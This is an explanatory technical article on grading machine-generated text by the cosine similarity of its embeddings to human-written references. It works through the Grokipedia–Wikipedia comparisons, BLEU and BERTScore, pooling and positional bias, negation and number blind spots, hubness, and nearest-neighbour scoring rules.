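# Scoring machine-generated text by embedding similarity to human-written references

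## What the method compares, and the assumption it makes

Embedding similarity scoring grades machine-written text by how closely it resembles human-written text. A trained model called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point or direction in space. A program then measures how close the machine-written text's embedding is to those of the human-written texts and returns a single similarity score. Developers use these scores to rank language model outputs, select or weight training documents, and reward a model during training.

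In October 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles come from its language model Grok. Almost all of them have a counterpart on Wikipedia, which volunteers write. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) used a program to score the similarity of 17,790 pairs of articles, each pair on the same subject. The scores averaged 0.862, so 0.87 would be an ordinary score for one pair.

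The number means that the embeddings of the two articles point in directions about 30 degrees apart. It does not mean that 87% of the sentences match or that 87% of the claims are true. The score also doesn't show which article is better, because swapping the two texts leaves it unchanged. Yasseri and Mohammadi state that their similarity measures do not assess factual accuracy or ideological framing, and their other measurements show how much two articles with a high score can differ. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words, compared with 6,280 for Wikipedia's. They were about four school grades harder to read on a standard readability formula, and they had 21 references per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 35. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), which announced the journal version of the work, puts the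 share of more extensively rewritten articles at 66%, so an average score of 0.862 is evidently compatible with a good deal of rewriting.

The figure also depends on the encoder. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, used a different one on 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia, and compared short overlapping passages instead of whole articles. Entries with a notice saying they came from Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest 0.77. Makowska and Bayer (2026), in *Art museums on Wikidata; comparing three comparisons of Grokipedia and Wikipedia*, point out that both studies used data from version 0.1, which xAI replaced around 20 November 2025. In the 1,394 articles that *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) examines, the average length fell from around 15,500 words in that version to 6,500 in the next.

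### From two texts to one number

The candidate is the machine-generated text being scored. A reference is a text, usually written by a person, to which the program compares the candidate, and the reference set is all the available references. In the encyclopedia case, the candidate is the Grokipedia article and the reference set contains only the Wikipedia article.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings *u* and *v* the formula is

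$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying each entry of *u* by the entry of *v* in the same position and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the candidate be (3, 4) and the reference (12, 5). Their dot product is 3 × 12 + 4 × 5 = 56, and their lengths are 5 and 13, so their cosine similarity is 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.862. The reference vector is more than twice as long as the candidate vector, but this doesn't affect the result because dividing by the lengths leaves only direction. The result can range from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

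If we add a second reference at (4, 3), its cosine with the candidate is 24 / 25 = 0.96, so it becomes the candidate's nearest neighbour, the reference whose embedding is closest. A program that scores by the nearest neighbour now returns 0.96 instead of 0.862, although the candidate hasn't changed. Other programs average over the *k* nearest references, or compare texts token by token (a token is a word or part of one), as BERTScore does.

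The similarity score is a proxy for quality, used because it is easier to measure. Quality here means how well a text serves its purpose, as established by informed readers or a direct check, regardless of which other texts it resembles. None of the arithmetic involves quality in this sense. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) also call similarity to a reference a proxy in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) applies the formula to explanations that models and people gave for their grades, and treats a high cosine as strong agreement between them. This is an interpretation, because two explanations may use much the same language about an essay and disagree over whether it is any good.

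### Why developers accept a proxy

Grading translations by hand is slow. For *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) recruited twenty judges to grade five sets of translations, two by people and three by commercial software. They gave each judge 250 translations to rate from 1 to 5, so ranking the five sets took up to 5,000 ratings. They argued that developers change their systems daily and cannot wait weeks or months to learn whether a change helped.

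A similarity score needs no judges, and the references often exist already as encyclopedia articles, news reports and forum posts. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of novelty in the writing of AI agents, drew 10 million human documents from Reddit. Once the embeddings are stored, comparing a candidate with a reference takes only a few hundred or a few thousand multiplications. The method saves less work where suitable references do not exist. Ito and colleagues note that people must then write and check them, and that many tasks need several for each input because the same information can take many equally good forms.

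Scoring machine-generated text by its similarity to human references is older than embeddings. Papineni and colleagues based their translation metric, BLEU, on the explicit assumption that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measured closeness by counting the words and short phrases that a translation shared with one or more human versions. In their first example, a fluent translation shared 17 of its 18 words with three references, while a garbled one shared 8 of 14. To keep nonsense from scoring well, they capped the credit for each word at the largest number of times it appeared in any single reference. A candidate consisting of "the" seven times would otherwise match on every word, but in their example the cap left it two matches out of seven. Two years later, *ROUGE* (2004) used a similar count to compare machine summaries with "ideal" ones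 written by people.

Metrics that count shared words penalise paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the reference "people like foreign cars" and two candidates. "People like visiting places abroad" shares two words with the reference but means something else, while "consumers prefer imported cars" shares one and means nearly the same. BLEU gives the first a higher score. Embeddings offered a remedy, since an encoder can place "foreign" near "imported" even though the words are spelled differently. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces two decades of metrics, from word overlap to embeddings and then to language models that grade text directly. The methods changed a great deal in that time but mostly kept the assumption that resemblance to a human text indicates quality.

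### Three uses

The simplest use of the method is to score individual outputs. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), on automated security analysis of mobile networks, combines a language-model judge's grade with the cosine similarity between a candidate answer and a reference answer, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The cosine serves as a check on the judge, which might otherwise reward a plausible but off-topic answer. The method can also score a whole collection. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (2025) compares machine-generated posts with real ones by averaging the cosine over every possible pair. Resemblance is much closer to the actual goal for such a dataset, which is meant to look real, than for an encyclopedia article or a security analysis, where it is only a proxy for quality.

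A developer can also use the score to weight each document in training. The crudest weighting is a cut-off, which gives documents above it a weight of one and the rest zero. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a related filter. Its developers generated about 150 million pairs of texts, sampled from them, and kept pairs with a cosine above 0.7, which left about 12 million for a further stage of training. The cut-off worked the same way, but they compared the two texts in each machine-generated pair with each other and used no human references.

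Finally, the score can be a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the cosine between an output and a reference text as the main reward for a model that is learning a language with little training material. If the cosine *s* is at or below a threshold τ, the reward is zero. Above the threshold, the reward is (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ). If τ were 0.70, for example, a cosine of 0.87 would give a reward of 0.17 / 0.30, or about 0.57.

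*RLNVR* (2025) adds some evidence of whether each reference worked, which cosine similarity alone does not provide. To reward a new social media post, its system multiplies the post's similarity to each past post by a measure of how well that past post did, and takes the largest product. A similarity of 0.9 to a post with a success weight of 0.3 gives 0.27, while a similarity of 0.6 to one with a weight of 0.8 gives 0.48, so the less similar post sets the reward.

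A mistaken score does the least damage in a ranking, where it misplaces one text. It does more in building a training set, because it changes what a later model learns from. It does the most as a reward, because training then pushes the model towards whatever raises the score.

### The argument behind the score

Embedding similarity does not determine whether closeness to the references is good. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of creative writing by language models, defines novelty as 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between a generated sentence and a reference corpus. A sentence whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.87 gets a novelty score of 0.13, which is poor for creative writing. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* also treats distance from the five nearest human authors as a sign of novelty. Neither choice is a mistake, but *LLM Review* cautions that a large distance may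 reflect randomness instead of better writing.

Anyone who reads a high similarity score as praise is therefore relying on an argument, and it has four premises:

1. The references are good.
2. The encoder registers what makes them good.
3. Closeness to them therefore indicates quality.
4. Departure from them indicates a defect.

Each can fail separately. Wikipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same error in Grokipedia's version. Identical passages get identical embeddings, so a passage copied with its mistake scores a perfect 1, and correcting the mistake could only lower the score. Papineni and colleagues listed good human translations as one of the two ingredients of their method, but this requirement is easy to forget when the references are whatever text was available.

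An embedding may not capture what makes a human-written reference good. Much of Wikipedia's value to a reader lies in its sources, but Yasseri and Mohammadi removed the reference lists before encoding the articles. This is sensible for comparing prose, but it means the quality of those lists could not affect the cosine similarity. Triedman and Mantzarlis caution that changing a word, or switching from active to passive voice, can alter the account of an event while the similarity stays high.

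Even if the references are sound and the encoder captures what makes them good, a candidate can still be close to them for the wrong reason. The cosine combines everything in the embedding, so agreement on subject and vocabulary can outweigh a difference in reasoning. *AutoSec-RAN* gives a likely example, an answer that repeats the language of a technical specification without analysing anything. Such an answer may have a high cosine similarity to the reference but a low grade from the judge.

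Even if every text close to a good reference is good, texts far from it may be good as well, so the assumption that distance means lower quality needs its own defence. Papineni and colleagues allowed for several references because a sentence typically has many perfect translations, but a larger set only covers the alternatives that somebody has already written down. Triedman and Mantzarlis place Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian actress Ellen David among those with low similarity to Wikipedia. It had a more readable summary and put her roles in a table, while Wikipedia's entry listed her films in one very long sentence. They also found that Grokipedia entries without the Wikipedia notice, which were less similar on average, were 13 times as likely as Wikipedia's own versions to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted. A low score can therefore accompany clearer presentation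 or worse sourcing, and cosine similarity alone does not distinguish between them.

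## Turning a document into a vector

To turn a document into an embedding, a program splits the text into tokens, fits the text to the encoder's length limit, runs the encoder, pools the output into a single vector and usually scales that vector to length 1. Most of these steps discard information, which then can't affect the similarity score.

### From tokens to one vector

Splitting a text into tokens loses little information, because a program can rejoin the tokens. But it often breaks numbers into pieces, which can cause trouble. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found that encoders had particular difficulty with numbers missing from their vocabulary.

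The length limit can have a much larger effect. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested two multilingual encoders, mGTE and jina-v3, which accept up to 8,192 tokens. At about four tokens to three English words, that is about 6,100 words, so an encoder with this limit would miss roughly the last fifth of a Grokipedia article of average length. If the program truncates the text, two articles that differ only after the cut have identical embeddings and a cosine of 1. An invented source or a false conclusion after the cut therefore doesn't lower the candidate's score.

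The alternative is to split the document into chunks and encode each one separately, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did with Grokipedia. This includes every passage, but the encoder processes each chunk without the context of the others. A chunk that begins "This is why the policy failed" leaves out both the policy and the reason, and no single embedding covers an argument whose premises and conclusion fall in different chunks.

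Tao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models*, write the encoding and pooling steps in this general form:

$$\{h_1,\dots,h_n\}=\mathcal{M}(x_1,\dots,x_n),\qquad v=f(h_1,\dots,h_n)$$

The encoder $\mathcal{M}$ takes *n* tokens and produces *n* vectors called hidden states, each of which represents one token in its context. The function *f* pools them into the embedding *v*. It may take the hidden state of one special token, average all of them, or compute a weighted average. If each hidden state has 1,024 entries, a text of 8,192 tokens is represented by about 8.4 million numbers before pooling and 1,024 after.

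An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it preserves the order of an argument only to the extent that the hidden states already reflect it. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) shows that they can. It shuffled the sentences of documents, which leaves the token counts unchanged. A measure based on token counts stayed near zero, while one based on hidden states rose as the shuffling increased. However, the hidden states came from a 27-billion-parameter language model given a prompt about coherence, and the measures compared whole collections of documents. The result doesn't show that a general-purpose encoder keeps the order of one document after pooling.

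Pooling also blurs a text that covers varied material. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derived the size of the effect for a text whose embedding is the plain average of *k* sentence embeddings, each of length 1. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two of the sentences. The average distance between the document's embedding and its sentences is then

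$$C_{\text{mean}}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

If a document's embedding is the plain average of its sentence embeddings, ten sentences with an average distance of 0.4 from each other have an average distance of 1 − √0.64 = 0.2 from the document. The more the sentences differ, the less the document's embedding resembles any of them. Real encoders only approximate a plain average, so Gao and colleagues also ran 600 ten-sentence texts through an encoder called bge-large. The rank correlation between how much a text's sentences differed from each other and how far they were from the whole text was 0.88.

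By the same arithmetic, one bad sentence can have little effect on a document's embedding. In a text of 100 sentences with the same variety, replacing one sentence's embedding with its exact opposite turns the document's embedding by less than 1.5 degrees, so its cosine with the original stays above 0.999.

Text near the start of a document can influence its embedding more than later text. Schuhmacher and colleagues joined Wikipedia articles on different subjects into single documents, encoded them in every possible order, and compared each document's embedding with those of the separate articles. With three English articles, jina-v3 gave average cosine similarities of 0.79 for the first article, 0.51 for the second and 0.46 for the third. Every article appeared in every position, so the articles' content cannot explain the difference. The gap varied with the encoder and the language. mGTE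 gave 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64 in English, but 0.94, 0.43 and 0.43 in German.

Ordinary documents show a milder version of this. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared 10,000 educational web passages with their beginnings, middles and ends. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave cosine similarities of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.78, and voyage-3-large gave 0.93, 0.88 and 0.87. Some of this is reasonable, since an opening often summarises what follows. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tried to separate the encoder's bias from people's writing habits, and still found that sentences counted for less the further they were from the start. Matching a reference's opening can therefore raise a candidate's score considerably. This is easy with encyclopedia articles, because the first paragraph nearly always defines the subject.

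The last step divides the vector by its length, as the cosine formula does anyway. This removes information about how varied the sentences are. The square root in Gao and colleagues' formula is the length of the averaged vector, which is 0.8 for the ten varied sentences and would be 1 for ten identical ones. After the division, both vectors have length 1.

### What contrastive training teaches

Most modern encoders learn what counts as similar through contrastive training. Developers supply an anchor text, a positive text that should lie close to it, and negative texts that should lie further away. A positive pair might be a question and a passage that answers it, or two sentences with the same meaning. A standard training loss is

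$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}/t}}{e^{s^{+}/t}+\sum_j e^{s_j/t}}$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the cosine between the anchor and the positive, $s_j$ is the cosine between the anchor and negative *j*, and *t* is a small constant called the temperature. Training adjusts the encoder to make *L* smaller, which moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negatives farther from it.

If the positive has a cosine of 0.9, a single negative has 0.7, and *t* is 0.05, the loss is about 0.018. If the negative's cosine is 0.3 instead, the loss is about 0.000006, and the encoder learns almost nothing from the example. Developers therefore look for texts that lie close to the anchor but belong to a different class, which Tao and colleagues call hard negatives. If the negatives are all about other subjects, an encoder can achieve a low loss by encoding little besides the subject.

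Under this objective, texts count as similar if they are related in the way the training pairs are, which mostly means sharing a subject and meaning. Truth, sound reasoning and good prose affect the embedding only if the pairs happen to separate texts by them. A careful essay and a careless one may both be positives for the same question, in which case training moves their embeddings towards the same point.

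Human ratings of similarity also tend to emphasize topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, examines a popular benchmark's scale, on which 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic but are not equivalent, and 1 that they are completely equivalent. Cao objects that this scale mainly rates topic and leaves out negation. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and almost every detail, but they contradict each other.

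Training an encoder on different examples can change which texts it separates. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes encoders' neglect of negation to a basic principle of text embedding, that words found in similar contexts should have similar representations. Opposites often occur in similar contexts, so they can end up with similar representations. The paper proposes training the encoder further on sets of three texts, generated by a language model, to teach it to respond to negation and hedging.

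### Why the same cosine can mean different things

Encoders also differ in the range of cosines they produce. Gao and colleagues embedded the sentences of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and a collection of scientific papers with three encoders. The average cosine between two sentences, converted from the distances they report, was about 0.8 for e5-large, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.2 for all-mpnet. A cosine of 0.87 is therefore only a little higher than average for two arbitrary sentences from the same source if it comes from e5-large, but it would be a very close match if it came from all-mpnet.

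An encoder with a narrow range of scores can still be useful. Gao and colleagues note that the three encoders perform about equally well in practical tasks, since a search engine only needs to put results in the right order. But a cut-off chosen for one encoder can't be reused for another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports an average cosine of just 0.71 between English texts and their Chinese translations, using a small multilingual encoder. It adds that a good translation can still score low, for instance one that renders "frenemies" with a Chinese expression meaning "plastic sisters".

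The cosine between two embeddings can depend on scaling choices that don't affect a model's predictions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommender models, which give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. For example, if a user's vector is (1, 1) and two items have vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), both dot products are 3 and the cosine between the items is 0.8. Multiplying the first entry of every item by 4 and dividing the first entry of every user by 4 changes the items to (4, 2) and (8, 1) and the user to (0.25, 1). Both predictions are still 3, but the cosine between the items rises to 0.94.

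If training scores only the predictions, both versions score equally well. Steck and colleagues show that in an extreme case a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Whether rescaling is permitted depends on the penalty that developers add to keep the numbers small. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices allows it, while separate penalties on the two matrices fix the scaling. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this fixed scaling gives the best similarities. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine similarity.

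Contrastive encoders generally normalise embeddings during training already, which is Bouhsine's (2026) main point in the reply *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. If training holds every embedding at length 1, the rescaling in the example is ruled out because it would change the lengths. Normalising after training is too late, because the rescaling has already changed the directions. So the proof by Steck and colleagues does not apply directly to encoders that normalise during training, including the widely used sentence-transformers family.

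Bouhsine goes further and says that the scores of such encoders reflect genuine semantic relationships, but the argument doesn't establish this. It rules out only arbitrary rescaling. The training pairs and the temperature still affect the scores, and an encoder can still give most of its weight to subject matter.

### Poor translations with high scores

*Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation* (Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when the translation company Welocalize replaced a dedicated quality model with cosine similarity. The old model came from the COMET family and had learned from human judgements of translations. The new scorer used Google's Gemini embeddings to encode the source text and its translation separately, and compared the two vectors.

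The researchers sampled 10,000 segments of text, mostly English, with translations into 38 languages. Human reviewers had marked 41.1% of the translations as acceptable and the rest as needing review. The cosines clustered between 0.94 and 0.99 for both groups, averaging 0.951 for the acceptable translations and 0.947 for those needing review.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable translation scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.627.

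Zaikis and colleagues first suspected a few embedding entries with unusually large average values. The top five of the 1,536 entries accounted for 24.9% of the total cosine similarity. Removing such entries hardly changed the ranking, because they added nearly the same amount to every score. Stretching the scores over a wider range didn't help either, because AUC depends only on their order, which stretching preserves. A model that combined cosine similarity with other measures of distance between the embeddings did worse, with an AUC of 0.561.

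Adding information from outside the embeddings did help. When the researchers trained a set of decision trees on the cosine and surface features of the text, the AUC rose to 0.751. Collectively, the surface features mattered more than the embedding-derived ones. For the best client account, the share of words that the company could approve without human review rose from 14.4% to 34.8%.

The comparison somewhat favours the decision trees over the cosine, because they were trained on 7,000 labelled segments from the same six client accounts, and some of the gain may come from fitting what these reviewers accept. The dedicated COMET model reached only 0.631, which suggests that the task is hard for other methods too. But Zaikis and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the crowded scores, which is that even a poor translation usually covers the same topic as its source, mentions the same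 things and uses related vocabulary.

Their experiment compares a translation with its source, without a human reference. The finding also applies to comparisons with a human reference, because a candidate and a reference on the same topic share names and vocabulary whether or not the candidate is any good. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) likewise treats translation scoring with and without a professional reference as two tests of the same encoders.

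The exact figures do not apply to articles written independently. Two such articles can differ in what they cover, so their cosine similarities may vary more than those of translations, and part of that variation may reflect differences in quality. Zaikis and colleagues think embedding similarity may still help to rank whole translation systems, whose outputs can differ more in meaning.

### Small edits that change the meaning

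Zaikis and colleagues list a dropped negation and a wrong number among the errors that barely change an embedding. Other researchers have tested such errors directly. Cao took a headline about polar bears and its paraphrase from the similarity benchmark, where people had rated the pair 0.96 out of 1, and added a negated version of the headline. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) made small changes to a long sentence about research grants. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that was supposed to detect when a rewrite had changed an instruction. The table gives cosines for pairs from all three studies.

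| Original | Compared with | Encoder | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | gte-base | 0.82 |
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" | The same sentence, negated | gte-base | 0.94 |
| "Additional funding may be available…" | "Additional funding may very well be available…" | SONAR | 0.96 |
| "Additional funding may be available…" | The same pair, with one sentence negated | SONAR | 0.98 |
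| "Withhold the study drug…" | "Administer the study drug…" | nomic-embed-text | 0.96 |

Cao ran the polar bear sentences through nine encoders. Eight placed the negation closer than the paraphrase to the original, and the ninth scored both 0.95. This example is harsher than average. Among benchmark pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the paraphrase and the negation were about equally likely to be closer.

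These comparisons mix differences in meaning with differences in wording, because a negation usually changes a word or two while a paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. Frias separated the two with a balanced set of sentence pairs, in which faithful and reversed versions each appeared in both close and distant wording. When the amount of shared wording was equal, the two best encoders distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. Good encoders therefore do capture reversals, but in ordinary text the effect of shared wording can outweigh that of the reversal. The set has only ten pairs for each combination in each of two tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

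The program Frias audited used a weaker encoder and approved all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, with cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups. The cosine did especially badly when an edit weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity.

Deng and colleagues ran a larger test of how encoders handle numbers, using 1,000 synthetic questions about finance. One question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the two possible answers are that Alice owns a 20% stake or a 5% stake. An encoder passes if it places the question closer to the right answer. Average accuracy across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was 74%, for decimals such as 0.8. On four-digit numbers, the encoders averaged no better than chance.

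Swapped names are even harder to detect from wording, because every word remains. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "The snake bites the tiger". Swapping the animals gives a false version with exactly the same words, while a true paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", shares far fewer. An average of fixed word vectors would be identical for the original and the false version. An encoder can separate them only through the context in its hidden states. The same is true if two people's names are swapped in an account of a lawsuit.

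Some of the missing information may still be in the embedding but have too little weight. Cao found that giving more weight to the entries that respond to negation improved encoders' performance on negation tasks without retraining. Because the new weights favour negation over topic, Cao applies them only where negation matters and keeps the original embeddings elsewhere.

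## Turning vectors into a similarity score

After an encoder produces the embeddings, a comparison rule reduces them to a score. Different rules can rank the same candidates differently, even with the same encoder and references.

### One reference or many

With a single reference *r*, the score of a candidate *x* is simply their cosine similarity, cos(*x*, *r*). With a reference set $\mathcal{R}$, the program has one cosine for every reference. The maximum rule keeps only the largest:

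$$s_{\max}(x)=\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\cos(x,r)$$

The alternative is to average over the candidate's *k* nearest neighbours, written $N_k(x)$:

$$s_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r\in N_k(x)}\cos(x,r)$$

Setting *k* to 1 gives the maximum rule again, and setting it to the number of references gives the average over the whole set.

To compare the rules, suppose embeddings have two entries and length 1, so a single angle describes each one. Four references lie at 0°, 10°, 20° and 90°. The first three are close together, as three conventional articles might be, and the fourth is unusual. Candidate A lies at 15°, B at 85° and C at 50°. B's three largest cosines with the references are 0.996 (at 90°), 0.423 (at 20°) and 0.259 (at 10°), which average 0.559.

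| Candidate | Maximum | Mean of 2 nearest | Mean of 3 nearest | Mean of all 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (15°) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.804 |
| B (85°) | 0.996 | 0.709 | 0.559 | 0.441 |
| C (50°) | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

Under the maximum rule, A and B tie for first place because each is 5° from a reference. Once the score includes a second neighbour, B drops to last, because the other references are unlike the one it resembles. Whether B deserves to drop depends on the quality of that reference, which the angles don't measure. If it is a spam page that slipped into the collection, the maximum rule rewards B for imitating spam. If it is the one excellent essay among three ordinary ones, averaging penalises B for resembling it.

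C is 30° from its nearest reference but still scores higher than B under every average. When all four references are averaged, the highest possible score is 0.82, for a candidate at about 27°, where there is no reference. Averaging over a whole collection therefore favours texts in the middle of it. This suits a developer who wants typical text, such as realistic social media posts, but is less suitable for finding the best article.

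For a fixed *k*, adding a reference can raise a candidate's score but never lower it. A fifth reference at 50°, for example, would raise C's maximum from 0.866 to 1. Scores from reference sets of different sizes therefore aren't comparable. Some methods, such as BETR, which selects training documents by rank, avoid raw cosines for similar reasons.

### Neighbours with grades

Automated essay grading has used nearest neighbours since the 1990s, with an addition that solves the problem of unusual references. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Thomas Landauer, Peter Foltz and Darrell Laham, 1998) describes the method. Latent semantic analysis is an early way of making embeddings. It counts how often each word occurs in each document of a large collection and compresses the counts to a few hundred dimensions, so two documents can be close without sharing many words. It ignores word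 order.

To grade a new essay, the program finds the *k* most similar essays among those that teachers have already graded. It then takes the average of their grades, weighted by similarity. If $g_r$ is the grade of essay *r*, the new essay's grade is

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_{r\in N_k(x)}\cos(x,r)\,g_r}{\sum_{r\in N_k(x)}\cos(x,r)}$$

Suppose the four references are student essays graded out of 6. The essays at 0°, 10° and 20° received 2, 3 and 2, and the unusual one at 90° received 6. With three neighbours, A gets 2.3, C gets 3.6 and B gets 4.5, the reverse of their order under the mean of the three nearest. If the teachers had instead given the first three essays 5, 4 and 5 and the unusual one 1, A would get 4.7, C 3.4 and B 2.5. The angles are the same in both cases, so whether being near 90° raises or lowers a score depends only on the grades.

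A reference set that contains only human writing has no such grades. Treating every reference as good gives them all the same grade, so the formula returns that grade for every candidate, however close or far. Similarity scoring avoids this by reporting the closeness itself. The essay grader uses closeness only to decide which teachers' judgements apply, and it needs bad essays as well as good ones. As long as the weights are positive, its weighted average can't exceed the highest grade among the neighbours, so an essay better than anything in the graded set can't receive a higher grade than the best of them.

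### Texts that are near everything

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some points are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, a tendency known as hubness. This can be a problem for the rules so far, which assume that a text's nearest neighbours are close to it because they are similar in meaning. The usual measure is a point's *k*-occurrence, the number of other points that have it among their *k* nearest. The average *k*-occurrence over a collection is always *k*. With *k* = 10, a text with a *k*-occurrence of 300 is a hub, and one with 0 is an antihub.

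Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the cause with random points whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. In many dimensions two such points are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths. In 768 dimensions a typical squared length is 768, so the squared distance between two typical points is about 1,536. The squared distance from a typical point to one with a squared length of 700 is only about 1,468. Because that point is slightly nearer the centre, it is slightly nearer to almost every other point and becomes a common nearest neighbour, or hub. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) adds that a hub is not guaranteed to be close to its neighbours in any meaningful sense. When all distances are nearly equal, a little noise can also change which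 point is nearest.

Hubs can still form under cosine similarity, even though it ignores vector length. Ignoring length would prevent them if embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, but Salvy and colleagues point out that real embeddings are denser in some directions than in others, and points in the dense regions become hubs. According to them, collecting more data doesn't help, because the unevenness is in the data itself.

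Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured hubness in a widely used family of text encoders by the skewness of the *k*-occurrences, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and rises as a few points account for most of the nearest neighbours. On a collection of newsgroup posts, four pretrained encoders had a skewness between 6.6 and 11.5. On two other collections it was only about 2, so the problem varies a good deal with the texts. Correcting for hubness on the newsgroup posts cut the errors of a nearest-neighbour topic classifier by a modest 7% to 9%.

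They also found 268 posts that were empty or contained only spaces. Ten of these each appeared in the ten-nearest-neighbour lists of more than 100 other texts, while 252 appeared in none. Some of those other texts were probably also blank, since identical texts have identical embeddings and tie for nearest. Even so, a few worthless documents in a reference set can fill a large share of the neighbour lists.

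*HypRAG* (2026) reports a more extreme case from document search, in which 6,980 queries each retrieved the top ten results from 100,000 passages. With one variant of an experimental encoder, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the results. At least 30% had to be missing, because the queries returned only 69,800 results in total, but the rest were missing because the same few passages appeared repeatedly. A reference set with this problem is effectively much smaller than the number of references it contains.

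Hubness among either the references or the candidates can distort a similarity score. A hub among the references determines the scores of many unrelated candidates, while an antihub never affects any. A candidate near the centre can be close to many references without being much like any of them. For example, Salvy and colleagues found a machine-generated picture of a bedroom that fell in the neighbourhoods of 64 real photographs before their correction and four after it.

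A common correction, which *MINER* (2026) describes for image search, subtracts two averages from each similarity: the query's mean similarity to its *k* nearest neighbours and the stored item's mean similarity to its own. Subtracting the second average reduces the credit for being close to an item that is close to everything. Subtracting the first is harmless in search because it is the same for every result of a query. In similarity scoring, though, a candidate's mean similarity to its *k* nearest references is the score $s_k(x)$ itself, so subtracting it would remove most of the information the developer wants, and the correction needs changing before it can be used. Salvy and colleagues do this by first rescaling distances among the real examples, then fitting each generated example to them separately and giving zero to those that do not fit.

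### Matching token by token

All of these rules compare one vector per text. BERTScore skips the pooling step and keeps a vector for every token. Let the candidate have *m* tokens with embeddings $x_i$ and the reference have *n* tokens with embeddings $r_j$. Zhang and colleagues define

$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,r_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(x_i,r_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

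Precision, *P*, is the average similarity between each candidate token and its best match in the reference. Recall, *R*, is the average similarity between each reference token and its best match in the candidate. Adding unsupported material tends to lower precision, and leaving things out tends to lower recall. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

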